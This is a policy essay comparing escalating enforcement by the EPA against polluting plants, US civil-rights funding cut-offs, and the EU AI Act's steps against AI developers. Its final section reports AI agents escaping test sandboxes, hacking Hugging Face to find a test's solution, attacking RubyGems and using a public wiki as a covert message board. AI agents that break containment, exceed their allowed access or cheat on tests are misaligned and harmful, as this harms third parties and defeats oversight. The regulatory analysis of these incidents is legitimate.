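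| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance of a large investment in pollution control | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

High-priority violators paid about 13 times as much in fines as ordinary violators, but their pollution did only 1.7 times as much damage.

The route out of high-priority status resembles the one in Harrington's model. A plant had to fix every outstanding violation, including minor ones, before it could leave. Of the high-priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49% returned to compliance, 26% became ordinary violators and 25% stayed where they were. None left without investing, partly because Blundell and colleagues treated leaving as evidence of an investment. At these rates a plant would stay for about two years on average and pay about $60,000 in fines, far more than the $221 penalties in Connecticut.

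### What high-priority status costs a plant

Blundell and colleagues inferred plants' costs from their behaviour. In their model, a plant that is out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. If plants invest to avoid $400,000 in expected fines but not to avoid $300,000, the investment must cost them between those amounts. Inspections and fines rise at different rates in different regions and industries, which helps to separate the cost of inspections from the cost of fines.

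They expressed each cost as the fine that would hurt the plant as much, and let these costs vary across plants. Six types account for nearly 98% of plants. The figures below are based on their estimates.

| Share of plants | Investment | One quarter as a high-priority violator | One inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | $450,000 | $5,600 | $37,400 |
| 17% | $218,000 | $38,500 | gain of $73,000 |
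| 17% | $369,000 | $11,500 | $14,200 |
| 13% | $300,000 | $48,600 | gain of $106,000 |
| 5% | $265,000 | gain of $9,300 | about zero |
| 2% | gain of $20,300 | $323,900 | $330,000 |

The cost of high-priority status excludes the additional fines and inspections that come with it. If all plants had the same costs, a quarter in high-priority status would cost a plant as much as a $10,900 fine. Publicity may be one source of this cost. During these years the EPA kept a watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. Blundell and colleagues cite research by Mary Evans suggesting that publishing the list brought plants unwelcome attention from local politicians and environmental groups.

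Among plants of the largest type, a high-priority violator loses about $25,000 a quarter compared with a plant in compliance. About $5,600 of this comes from the status itself, $11,600 from additional inspections and $8,000 from additional fines. Fines are less than a third of the total, so most of the procedure effect comes from scrutiny.

In actual dollars, the burden is probably larger. According to survey data that Blundell and colleagues cite, plants that bought air-pollution equipment spent an average of $1.1 million, which is 2.4 times the $450,000 in the table. The difference suggests that each dollar of fines costs a plant about $2.40, perhaps because a fine also brings legal bills and damages the plant's reputation.

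### Removing the escalation

Blundell and colleagues then used the model to simulate a policy that gave ordinary and high-priority violators the same fines, removed the direct cost of high-priority status and kept total fines unchanged. Inspectors still visited high-priority violators more often. In the long run, the share of plants in high-priority status rose from 1.4% to 30.8%, and the damage from air pollution rose by 164%, from $1.53 million to $4.04 million per plant per quarter.

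The 164% increase is imprecisely estimated and may be too high. The standard error on the $4.04 million is $1.19 million, so the estimate is compatible with anything from a small increase to a quadrupling. The model also assigns each plant the average pollution of plants with the same status in its region and industry. If high-priority violators pollute more partly because they are larger, an ordinary plant that became one would not pollute as much as the model assumes.

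The result also depends on the plants that appear to gain from inspections. The two types with large gains make up 30% of plants, almost exactly the share that ends up in high-priority status when the ladder is flat. These plants would apparently stay there permanently, because high-priority status would bring them more inspections at almost no extra cost. Blundell and colleagues note that a study in India also found that inspections can benefit plants, but it is hard to believe that nearly a third of American plants would choose to remain serious offenders to get inspected.

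Even if they would, it would take a very long time. Between 2007 and 2013, only about 0.2% of plants without high-priority status entered it each quarter. At that rate, about 7% of them would enter within ten years, and the average wait would be more than a century. The 164% comes from comparing two distant long-run averages and is not a forecast of what would follow a change in policy.

When Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants have the same costs, pollution damage rose by only 21%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. This bears on Raymond's objection to Harrington because, in this model, differences between plants strengthen the case for escalation. But they also make the size of the benefit depend on costs that nobody observes directly.

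A related result is more robust. If the EPA stopped escalating penalties for repeat violations, it would have to raise average fines by 519%, to about six times the baseline, to keep pollution at its current level. Even if all plants were identical, it would need nearly five times the baseline. Escalation therefore seems to let the EPA achieve the same air quality with much lower fines, because it concentrates them on plants that have already failed to respond.

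Making fines escalate more steeply would achieve little, since doubling them for high-priority violators would cut pollution damage by only 3.3%. This fits the criminologists' view that making a penalty more severe deters less than making it more likely. Fines equal to the full damage done would cut pollution by 13.7%, but the regulator would have to be willing to impose an average fine 173 times the baseline.

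### Doubts about the compliance figures

According to official records, plants complied in 95.6% of quarters. The two-group model alone cannot explain so high a rate, since firms in the worked example complied only 31% of the time. Compliance may be cheap for most plants, or the records may overstate it.

According to Heyes, "compliant" is almost always the default category and means only that the agency has not shown a violation. A 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air-pollution limits really were. Another early study found that 65% of industrial sources broke the limits at some point, but only 11% of the time, and that their excess emissions came to 10% of the standards. Both estimates are decades old, but Blundell and colleagues used the same default, counting a plant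 as compliant if its inspection was overdue and there was no sign of a violation.

They also treated plants' own reports as accurate, reasoning that the expected penalty for deliberately deceiving regulators is far greater than the penalty for excess emissions. That argument is weaker for a plant that thinks nobody will check. Heavier scrutiny may also encourage concealment. Heyes has argued that firms can make themselves harder to inspect, for example by buying land around a plant so that inspectors with remote sensors must stand further away. More frequent inspections make such investments more attractive, while more thorough ones make them less so.

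Mild penalties at the lower steps may help here. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a firm must both keep its pollution controls running and report any failure. If the fine for a failure is too high, firms stop reporting, and broken equipment stays broken. A regulator that relies on self-reports therefore has a reason other than weakness to go easy on a first violation.

The most basic objection is that the puzzle itself may not exist. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, examined enforcement data from Norway and found that minor violations were common and laxly enforced. In an earlier version, *A dissolving paradox*, they add that serious violations were less common and faced credible threats of harsh punishment. Ordinary theory predicts both patterns without leverage. Before they separated minor violations from serious ones,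 the data seemed to confirm Harrington's observation, since inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations seemed fairly rare. They caution that their finding may apply only to Norway, but they also argue that nobody had documented the paradox well anywhere else.

The American figures from 2007 to 2013 partly support them. Ordinary violators faced a fine in fewer than 3% of quarters, while high-priority violators faced one in 12% and paid far more, so punishment for serious cases is neither rare nor trivial. But $60,000 in fines over two years is much less than the $450,000 cost of an investment for the most common type of plant, so fines alone do not explain why plants invest. The rest of the incentive must come from inspections, high-priority status itself and the prospect of escaping both.

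### How much depends on the last step

Blundell and colleagues' model contains no closure orders. Plants go out of business at a fixed rate of about 0.3% per quarter, whatever the regulator does. The model still reproduces the shares of plants in each status and the rates of inspection and investment fairly well. Plants have enough reason to act because the middle steps are frequent and expensive, even if they do not believe the regulator would close them.

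Plants may still have feared the last step. The estimated cost of high-priority status includes anything about it that plants dislike, which could include the prospect of a court case. In Norway, the threat of harsh punishment for serious violations seems to have been believable, and Nyborg and Telle give it much of the credit. But in both countries, a regulator could plausibly impose the penalties at issue on a working factory, which sets them apart from a ban on all of a firm's business and from the EU's fines on large member states.

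In 2014 the EPA narrowed the list of violations that lead to high-priority status and abolished the watch list. Some plants that would have become high-priority violators under the old rules must have remained ordinary violators, while facing the same threat of court action. If the intermediate sanctions provide most of the deterrence, those plants should have become slower to invest in pollution control than plants the change did not affect, whereas the change should have made little difference if plants are deterred mainly by fear of the courts.

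## The threat to cut off federal funds under American civil-rights law

American civil-rights agencies enforce the law by threatening to cut off an institution's federal funds. In the 1960s the government cut off funds to about 200 segregated school districts. For decades afterwards it settled nearly every case by negotiation. Since 2025 it has frozen or cancelled research money at several universities without first following the steps the law sets out. We can therefore compare the same penalty when the government used it often, rarely, and outside the legal procedure.

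### The steps before funds end

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Title IX, a 1972 law, forbids sex discrimination in education programmes that do. The two laws have almost identical enforcement clauses. Congressional Research Service's *Enforcing the Antidiscrimination Mandates of Title VI and Title IX* (2025) lists what an agency must do before it ends or refuses funds:

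1. It notifies the recipient of the alleged violation.
2. It tries to get the recipient to comply voluntarily.
3. If that fails, it offers a hearing, which resembles a trial, and makes an express finding on the record that the recipient has failed to comply.
4. The head of the agency sends a full written report to the responsible committees of the House and Senate.
5. The agency waits another 30 days before the funds end.

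The agency may cut off funds only to the programme in which it found the violation. It can instead use "any other means authorized by law", usually by asking the Justice Department to sue.

A recipient can lose money before a formal cutoff, because an agency may delay decisions on new grants while a case is open. In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that the federal education commissioner was holding up school districts' applications indefinitely to avoid hearings, and in 1966 Congress set time limits on such delays. Justice Department guidance says that agencies generally should not withhold payments under grants they have already approved.

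### Whether districts with more to lose desegregated more

The Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, but Southern districts barely changed for ten years. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported in 1969 that fewer than 2% of Black pupils in each of seven Southern states had attended desegregated schools in 1963–64. Title VI then allowed the government to withhold federal funds, and a 1965 law greatly increased the funds that schools with poor pupils could lose.

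The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) first cut off funds on 13 May 1966, to 12 school districts, according to JURIST's *Federal government denied funding to segregated school districts* (2009). GAO's *Administration of Enforcement Procedures Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act* (1972), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that HEW had opened 545 formal proceedings and cut off funds to 202 districts by the end of 1971, and that 201 of the 202 later complied.

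Districts also faced lawsuits and changing politics, so these totals do not show that the money caused the change. In *Paying for Progress* (2009; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010), Cascio, Gordon and colleagues isolated the money's effect by using a quirk in the 1965 law. A district's grant depended on its number of poor children multiplied by half its state's average spending per pupil, so two equally poor districts in different states could have quite different sums at stake.

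Cascio and colleagues studied 916 districts in ten Southern states in the 1966–67 school year. Poor districts generally desegregated less than rich ones, but this gap was smaller in high-spending states, where poor districts had more to lose, as expected if the threat worked. Each extra $100 per pupil at stake, in 2007 dollars, made a district 8.4 percentage points less likely to have only token desegregation, defined as fewer than 2% of its Black pupils attending school with white pupils. The average grant was $277 per pupil, which implies a fall of about 23 points. Potential grants had no significant relationship with desegregation in 1964, before the programme existed, which makes it less likely that larger grants went to districts already more willing to desegregate.

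Most of the districts that responded did just enough to keep their money, moving into the range of 2% to 6%, which would usually have satisfied HEW that year. Larger grants had no detectable effect on higher levels of desegregation. Cascio and colleagues estimate that the grants explain about 36% of the shift away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966.

This is the clearest evidence of a threat effect in any of the systems described so far. All the districts were subject to the same national guidelines, so differences in what they knew probably don't explain why those with more money at stake responded more. The threat was also real, since HEW had delayed or ended funds for more than 20% of districts by 1966. But the estimate measures only the effect of having more money at stake, not how much the law as a whole changed Southern schools.

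Cascio and colleagues also calculate that the average district would have needed $1,200 per pupil to move beyond token desegregation, about 72% of its spending per pupil. This treats the loss of funds as certain for a district that refused. In South Carolina, the only state with suitable figures, HEW withheld money from about 28% of the districts that appeared to fall short. If districts expected similar odds, their expected loss was only about $340 per pupil. The districts' response also suggests that a risk slightly below Paternoster's proposed 30% threshold can influence behaviour when the sum at stake is large.

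Some districts preferred to give up federal funds rather than desegregate. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported that a number of districts that had not been sued believed this would let them avoid desegregation indefinitely. In other districts, cutting funds would have hurt Black pupils most. News reports alleged that these districts spent local money mainly on white schools and left Black schools to depend on federal grants.

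The government also found it harder to act against a powerful city. In July 1965, parents and civil-rights groups in Chicago filed a detailed complaint about segregation in the city's schools (Theoharis, *This Day in History*). The education commissioner held up about $30 million in federal funds that autumn, but the government released the money within days after Mayor Richard Daley complained to President Lyndon Johnson.

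### From frequent use to neglect

GAO also recorded how far HEW took each of the 201 proceedings it opened after 27 May 1968, when the Supreme Court told districts to desegregate without further delay.

| Outcome by the end of 1971 | Districts |
|---|---|
| Complied without a hearing | 63 |
| Complied before or after the hearing examiner's decision | 55 |
| Complied during or after an appeal within HEW | 45 |
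| Complied after the report to Congress, before funds ended | 4 |
| Lost funds, then complied | 7 |
| Won the latest decision | 3 |
| Case still open | 24 |

Only 7 of these 201 districts, about 3%, lost their funds. The other 195 terminations came from the 344 proceedings that HEW had opened earlier, a rate of 57%. We would expect this pattern if the first wave of terminations convinced other districts that HEW was serious, so that later ones gave in before losing their funds.

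Two other changes could explain the same pattern. In July 1969 the Nixon administration announced that it would rely mainly on lawsuits instead of cutting off funds. Also, a district counted as complying if it came under a final court order and promised to obey it. Of the 11 districts whose cases reached Congress, five complied by coming under a court order and six by submitting an acceptable plan. The later figures therefore include some compliance that resulted from court action rather than the funding threat.

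The steps were also slow. In 20 cases that GAO examined closely, HEW had negotiated for an average of 33 months before opening formal proceedings. Appeals took another six months on average. The seven districts that lost funds went without them for 6 to 445 days.

Enforcement then weakened further. HEW found that 113 districts had gone back on approved desegregation plans or otherwise failed to comply in the 1970–71 school year, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Adams v. Richardson* (1973). It opened proceedings against seven and referred eight to the Justice Department, which sued three. Another 74 were still breaking the rules and receiving federal money, and the court ordered HEW to act. In 1975 the same court found that HEW was still relying on negotiation and reluctant to use sanctions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Adams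 v. Richardson*.

Districts may have broken their promises because the threat had faded, but these failures do not prove it, since the courts were also demanding more of them by then. The long-run results of Cascio and colleagues are consistent with a fading threat. Districts with larger grants at stake in 1966 were less likely to need a court order in 1968 and 1970, but by 1972 the effect had roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. Despite about 200 earlier terminations, the threat lost its force once the government stopped carrying it out.

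### Fifty years of Title IX without a cut-off

Commentators often say that no institution has ever lost its federal money under Title IX. The best-supported version of this claim covers only the Department of Education. The New York Sun's *Red States Defying Biden's Title IX Rules Is a Risk* states that the department has never revoked a school's funding for breaking Title IX. Because no comprehensive list of terminations exists, the Congressional Research Service says only that terminations under federal civil-rights laws appear to have been rare in the past 30 years. Both statements were accurate until 2025, when the government began to freeze money.

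Agencies normally close Title IX cases with a resolution agreement, in which a school promises specific changes. According to Justia's *Federal Funding Agency Methods to Enforce Compliance*, the Justice Department tells staff in its manual that these agreements are the main way to enforce the law and that ending funds is a last resort.

Title IX seems to have changed much without funds being cut off. Jordan (2024), writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, credits it with opening opportunities for women in higher education and, most famously, in school and college sport. It is hard to tell how much of this the threat caused, because almost every college takes federal money and so is subject to the law. The few that refuse the money, such as Hillsdale College and Christendom College, differ too much from the rest to serve as a comparison. Students can also sue colleges directly, and attitudes to women's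 education changed over the same period.

Compliance is incomplete, especially in schools. In *Far From the Finish Line*, Quaglia reports that the Department of Education had 118 Title IX athletics cases under investigation in January 2023 and judges that progress in school sport is lacking. In *Title IX's Unrealized Potential to Prevent Sexual Violence*, Silbaugh (2023) found that university administrators concentrate far more on handling assaults after they happen than on preventing them, and links this to increasingly detailed federal requirements for how colleges respond. Colleges that want to avoid an investigation have good reason to perfect the procedures that investigators will check, even if students are no safer. A procedure effect can therefore improve compliance without doing much to achieve the rule's purpose.

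An investigation takes up a college's staff time and brings legal fees and bad publicity. These burdens could explain why colleges sign agreements even when they do not expect to lose funds. An estimate of their size, like the one Blundell and colleagues made for factories, would help show how much of the compliance they explain.

There are signs that the threat to cut off funds had lost credibility. When the Biden administration extended Title IX's protections for transgender students in 2024, several Republican governors told schools to ignore the new rules. The New York Sun's article cited the lack of past cut-offs as a reason to think the schools might keep their funding. But the governors also objected to the rules on principle, and some states went to court, so they might have resisted a credible threat too.

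### Money frozen before any finding

In 2025 the Trump administration used the penalty on a much larger scale than its recent predecessors and largely ignored the usual order of steps. One dispute was over Maine's policy on transgender girls in girls' sport. Education Week's *Does Title IX Exclude Trans Girls?* (2025) reports that the federal health department found a violation four days after opening its investigation, without contacting the state education department or the governor's office. In April the Department of Agriculture froze money for child nutrition programmes in Maine.

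Maine sued, and a federal judge found that the freeze was probably unlawful. The department had not offered a hearing or notified Congress as the law requires, and it had cut programmes in which nobody alleged discrimination. In May the department agreed not to freeze Maine's funds without following the Title IX steps. The state had not changed its sports policy, and the Justice Department was by then suing over it, which is one of the ways the law allows the government to enforce Title IX.

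The largest dispute was with Harvard. In April 2025 a federal antisemitism task force demanded changes to the university's admissions, academic programmes and handling of protests. Harvard refused, and the task force froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts. The statute required the government to notify Harvard of the alleged violations first, but it did not formally do so until June, according to JNS's *Justice Department appeals dismissal of Jew-hatred lawsuit against Harvard*.

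In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation for Harvard's refusal and that the government had not followed Title VI's procedure. She restored more than $2.6 billion. The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 5 October 2026. KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026) reports that Harvard was receiving the money again by then. The judges had not ruled by late November.

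The government also sued Harvard under Title VI in March 2026, seeking to recover nearly $1 billion in past grants. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed that case in August. He found too little evidence that Harvard was still breaking the law after the June 2025 notice and said that Title VI exists to secure compliance, not to punish past violations. The government has appealed.

Other universities settled. Columbia, which had lost about $400 million in grants and contracts, agreed in July 2025 to pay the government $200 million over three years and another $21 million to settle claims of employment discrimination. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the government restored most of the grants. Brown, Cornell and Northwestern also reached agreements that year. According to the Standing for Freedom Center's *UPenn Faces Backlash Over Treatment of Female Swimmers*, the government had paused $175 million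 for the University of Pennsylvania over a transgender swimmer. The university later agreed to change its rules for women's sport.

Researchers at the University of California sued after agencies cancelled more than $900 million of the university's grants. Many of these cuts were unrelated to alleged discrimination by the university. Agencies had searched grant applications for words such as "diversity", and the researchers argued that this punished their views. CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reports that court orders restored almost all of the money. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. The case therefore supports universities on free speech but does not settle what happens when an agency skips Title VI's steps.

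### The government's case and the universities' case

The government says it acted because universities failed to protect Jewish students, and there is some support for this outside the administration. Judge Stearns wrote in 2024 that Harvard had "failed its Jewish students". The normal procedure is also slow, and a student who complains of harassment might graduate before an agency finishes negotiating. Mark Goldfeder, who directs a Jewish legal advocacy group, told JNS that a university that drew federal money while breaking its promise to obey the law owes that money even if it later improves.

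In court, the government has mainly relied on powers other than civil-rights law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government said it had ended Columbia's contracts under a rule allowing cancellation "for convenience", and its grants under a rule about awards that no longer serve an agency's priorities. In the Harvard appeal, the government's lawyer argued that the case was a contract dispute that belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court for claims against the government. The lawyer added that "there's no First Amendment right to money", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026).

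Hills (2026), in *Ending the "Woke" Wars*, notes that earlier presidents also used vague powers over federal money to impose disputed civil-rights requirements, such as Nixon's affirmative-action rules for contractors. Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, argued that agencies should threaten to cut funds more often, partly because a cut-off shows other recipients that the agency is serious. Pasachoff was writing about state and local governments that break the terms of their grants, and did not defend skipping the required steps.

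Harvard replies that the government punished it for refusing political demands and that its claims would exist without any contract. Judge Burroughs found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews. At the appeal hearing, Judge Sandra Lynch noted that there had been no investigation or findings. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* reports that Judge Gustavo Gelpí asked whether it mattered that Harvard was already taking steps under earlier settlements. But Judge Joshua Dunlap pressed Harvard's lawyer on whether the university could make its claims without a contract, so the outcome is uncertain.

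The government's point about speed is weaker than its point about the harm to students, because Title VI already lets an agency ask the Justice Department to sue, as the government eventually did, and agencies can delay new awards while they investigate. The argument about which court should hear the case is stronger. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that courts now send many grant disputes to the claims court unless they involve free speech. However, Ferrarin's *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal appeals court in Boston refused to pause a ruling that bars the government from ending awarded grants solely because the president's priorities have changed.

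### Whether using the penalty restores belief in it

Experience in the 1960s suggests that using the penalty repeatedly makes the threat believable, and that districts soon stop believing it when the penalty is no longer used. HEW restored the threat by acting against hundreds of districts rather than one, usually after telling them what they had to change. Districts that met the guidelines could expect their money on time.

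The 2025 freezes have had mixed effects on the threat's credibility. Every university now knows that the government is willing to stop very large payments, but Harvard and the California researchers have shown that a court may order the money back. Several universities settled rather than wait for a court. Some school boards still resisted. In Virginia, the Loudoun County School Board voted in 2025 to defy a Title IX order with almost $46 million at stake, according to Daily Citizen's *Loudoun County Schools Defy Education Department Over Multiple Title IX Violations*.

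A freeze, unlike a threatened cut-off, takes money from the recipient immediately. In the formula for L, this moves much of the cost of the last step into f(1), the cost of the first. A university that is certain it would win in court may still settle, because it has to pay staff and keep laboratories running in the meantime. We therefore can't infer much from a settlement about whether the university expected the cut to be permanent.

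### Compliance with the rule or only a settlement

In the 1960s, anyone could check whether a district had changed by counting how many Black pupils attended school with white pupils. HEW set out in its guidelines roughly how much improvement it wanted, and districts got their funds back by submitting an acceptable plan or coming under a court order. The threat produced modest compliance with the rule itself.

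The 2025 settlements are harder to judge. Columbia's agreement required payments and regular reports on matters such as admissions, well beyond the complaints about antisemitism. The government had cut the university's funds before holding a hearing or making a finding on the record, so there was no agreed account of the breach against which to measure improvement. The University of Pennsylvania's agreement is closer to ordinary compliance, because it dealt with the dispute's original subject, the rules for women's teams. But the NCAA had already restricted eligibility for women's competitions before the government paused the university's funds, so the freeze may have changed little in practice.

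Harvard did not settle, and Judge Stearns found too little evidence that it was still violating Title VI after June 2025. The freeze could have frightened the university into improving. The finding could also reflect the earlier settlements or the timing of the incidents in the lawsuit, most of which dated from the 2023–24 academic year, when protests over the war in Gaza were at their height.

A better test would compare harassment reports from before and after 2025 at universities that settled, universities that sued, and similar universities that kept their funding throughout. If reports fell equally in all three groups, the settlements probably did not cause the decline. Surveys of Jewish students would be more reliable than official complaints, because a university under pressure may record complaints differently and students may become more willing to complain.

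## The European Union's enforcement steps against AI developers

The European Union gained its powers over developers of general-purpose AI models only on 2 August 2026, whereas the American government has been able to cut off funds under civil-rights law since 1964. The AI Act uses "general-purpose" for models that can do many kinds of task. By 6 December, the European Commission had sent formal questions to dozens of companies but had announced no fine and had taken no model off the market. Four months is too short to show whether the harshest penalties deter developers, but we can compare some of what developers did before and after the first enforcement steps.

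### What developers must do

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the possibility of large-scale harm through, for example, cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. They must report serious incidents and tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

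The duties began on 2 August 2025, although the Act as adopted gives companies until August 2027 for models released by that date. During the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties. Its AI Office, which supervises the developers, held informal "technical compliance dialogues" about how companies assess and reduce risks. These talks correspond to the wide base of Braithwaite's pyramid. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office sees them as "a first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after August 2026, keeping its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

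### The steps and their legal basis

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | None | Discuss a company's practices informally | Since August 2025 |
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies, and later OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model, or have experts test it | None announced |
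| Request for measures | 93 | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. According to Mondaq, a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the limit at 1%. The 3% figure is probably right, because Mondaq places the 1% limit in a different article of the AI Act, which covers misleading the authorities about AI systems (the products built on models). If so, a developer can be fined as much for refusing to answer as for breaking the rule the question was about.

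If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it may ask for, including source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the same level of access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

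Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a company to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may first hold a formal discussion, called a structured dialogue. If the company offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies avoid a finding that they broke the law by promising changes.

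Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts that clock, up to a total of ten years, so even a request with no visible follow-up gives the Commission more time to impose a fine.

The Commission can skip steps. It can demand measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, and in an emergency it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, without opening proceedings first. The formula for L in the first section assumed that a firm moves up one step at a time, but an AI developer that has received only a letter must also allow for a jump to nearly the most severe sanction.

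A withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that use the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises software teams to prepare by making it easy to switch to another model, though he considers a recall unlikely. A recall would be hardest to carry out for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot get the copies back. Fines have no such side effects and are probably more credible to developers. They could also be very large, since Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the €15 million limit is higher than 3% of turnover, so a small developer could in principle face a fine that is a large part of its sales.

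### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta had not signed by 30 July 2026.

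The Commission uses the Code to decide whom to watch more closely. In its guidelines, it says it will place more trust in signatories, while other developers should expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. This resembles Harrington's two groups of polluting factories, except that AI developers earn lighter treatment by promising to follow the Code rather than by passing an inspection.

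Signing therefore reduces the expected burden of the early steps, whether or not the developer believes it will ever be fined, but the size of this reduction is unknown. Signing does not rule out scrutiny, since both companies that the Commission questioned about escaped agents are signatories.

### From the first requests to the threat of a recall

Before August 2026, the AI Office could examine a model only if the developer agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic's Mythos model caused friction. According to IAPP, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed", access to Mythos.

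Two incidents in July were an early test of the powers. On 9 July an OpenAI agent, a program that uses AI models to carry out tasks by itself, escaped from a cybersecurity test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the solution to the test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems through an internet connection that a configuration mistake had left open.

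The Commission's powers began on 2 August, and it first used them later that month. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received information requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology.

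The Commission sent two sets of requests. In the first, it asked developers of advanced models about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

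AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Responding took staff time and legal fees but brought the recipients little publicity, since nobody outside the Commission knew who they were. Publishing a list of the companies without summaries would have increased the burden on them with almost no extra work for the AI Office.

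On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki based in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

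In the same month, researchers also reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

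The Commission later confirmed that it had asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, including whether any had affected the EU, and about changes they had since made to their risk assessments and safety practices. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel helped write the questions. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

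On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the same position on 6 December. Some headlines in October had already said the EU was investigating, but a request for information is not a formal proceeding and does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

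### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The July incidents happened during tests, and several legal experts think the Act does not apply to them. If they are right, the Commission could not fine either company for letting its agents escape, however serious the damage.

According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, giving Hugging Face as an example. This may be why the Commission asked both companies whether their incidents had affected the EU. The problem with this reading is that a company's duties depend on where its escaped agent happens to go. If two developers ran equally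 careless tests, the rules would cover only the one whose agent reached a European company.

Another answer relies on Article 55, which lists the extra duties of companies whose models carry systemic risk. KultureGeek explains that these companies must assess and reduce the risks of developing their models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. On this view, a company that already sells advanced models in the EU would have breached the article by assessing risks poorly, and the escape would be evidence of that. Bloomberg's sources also described the case as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

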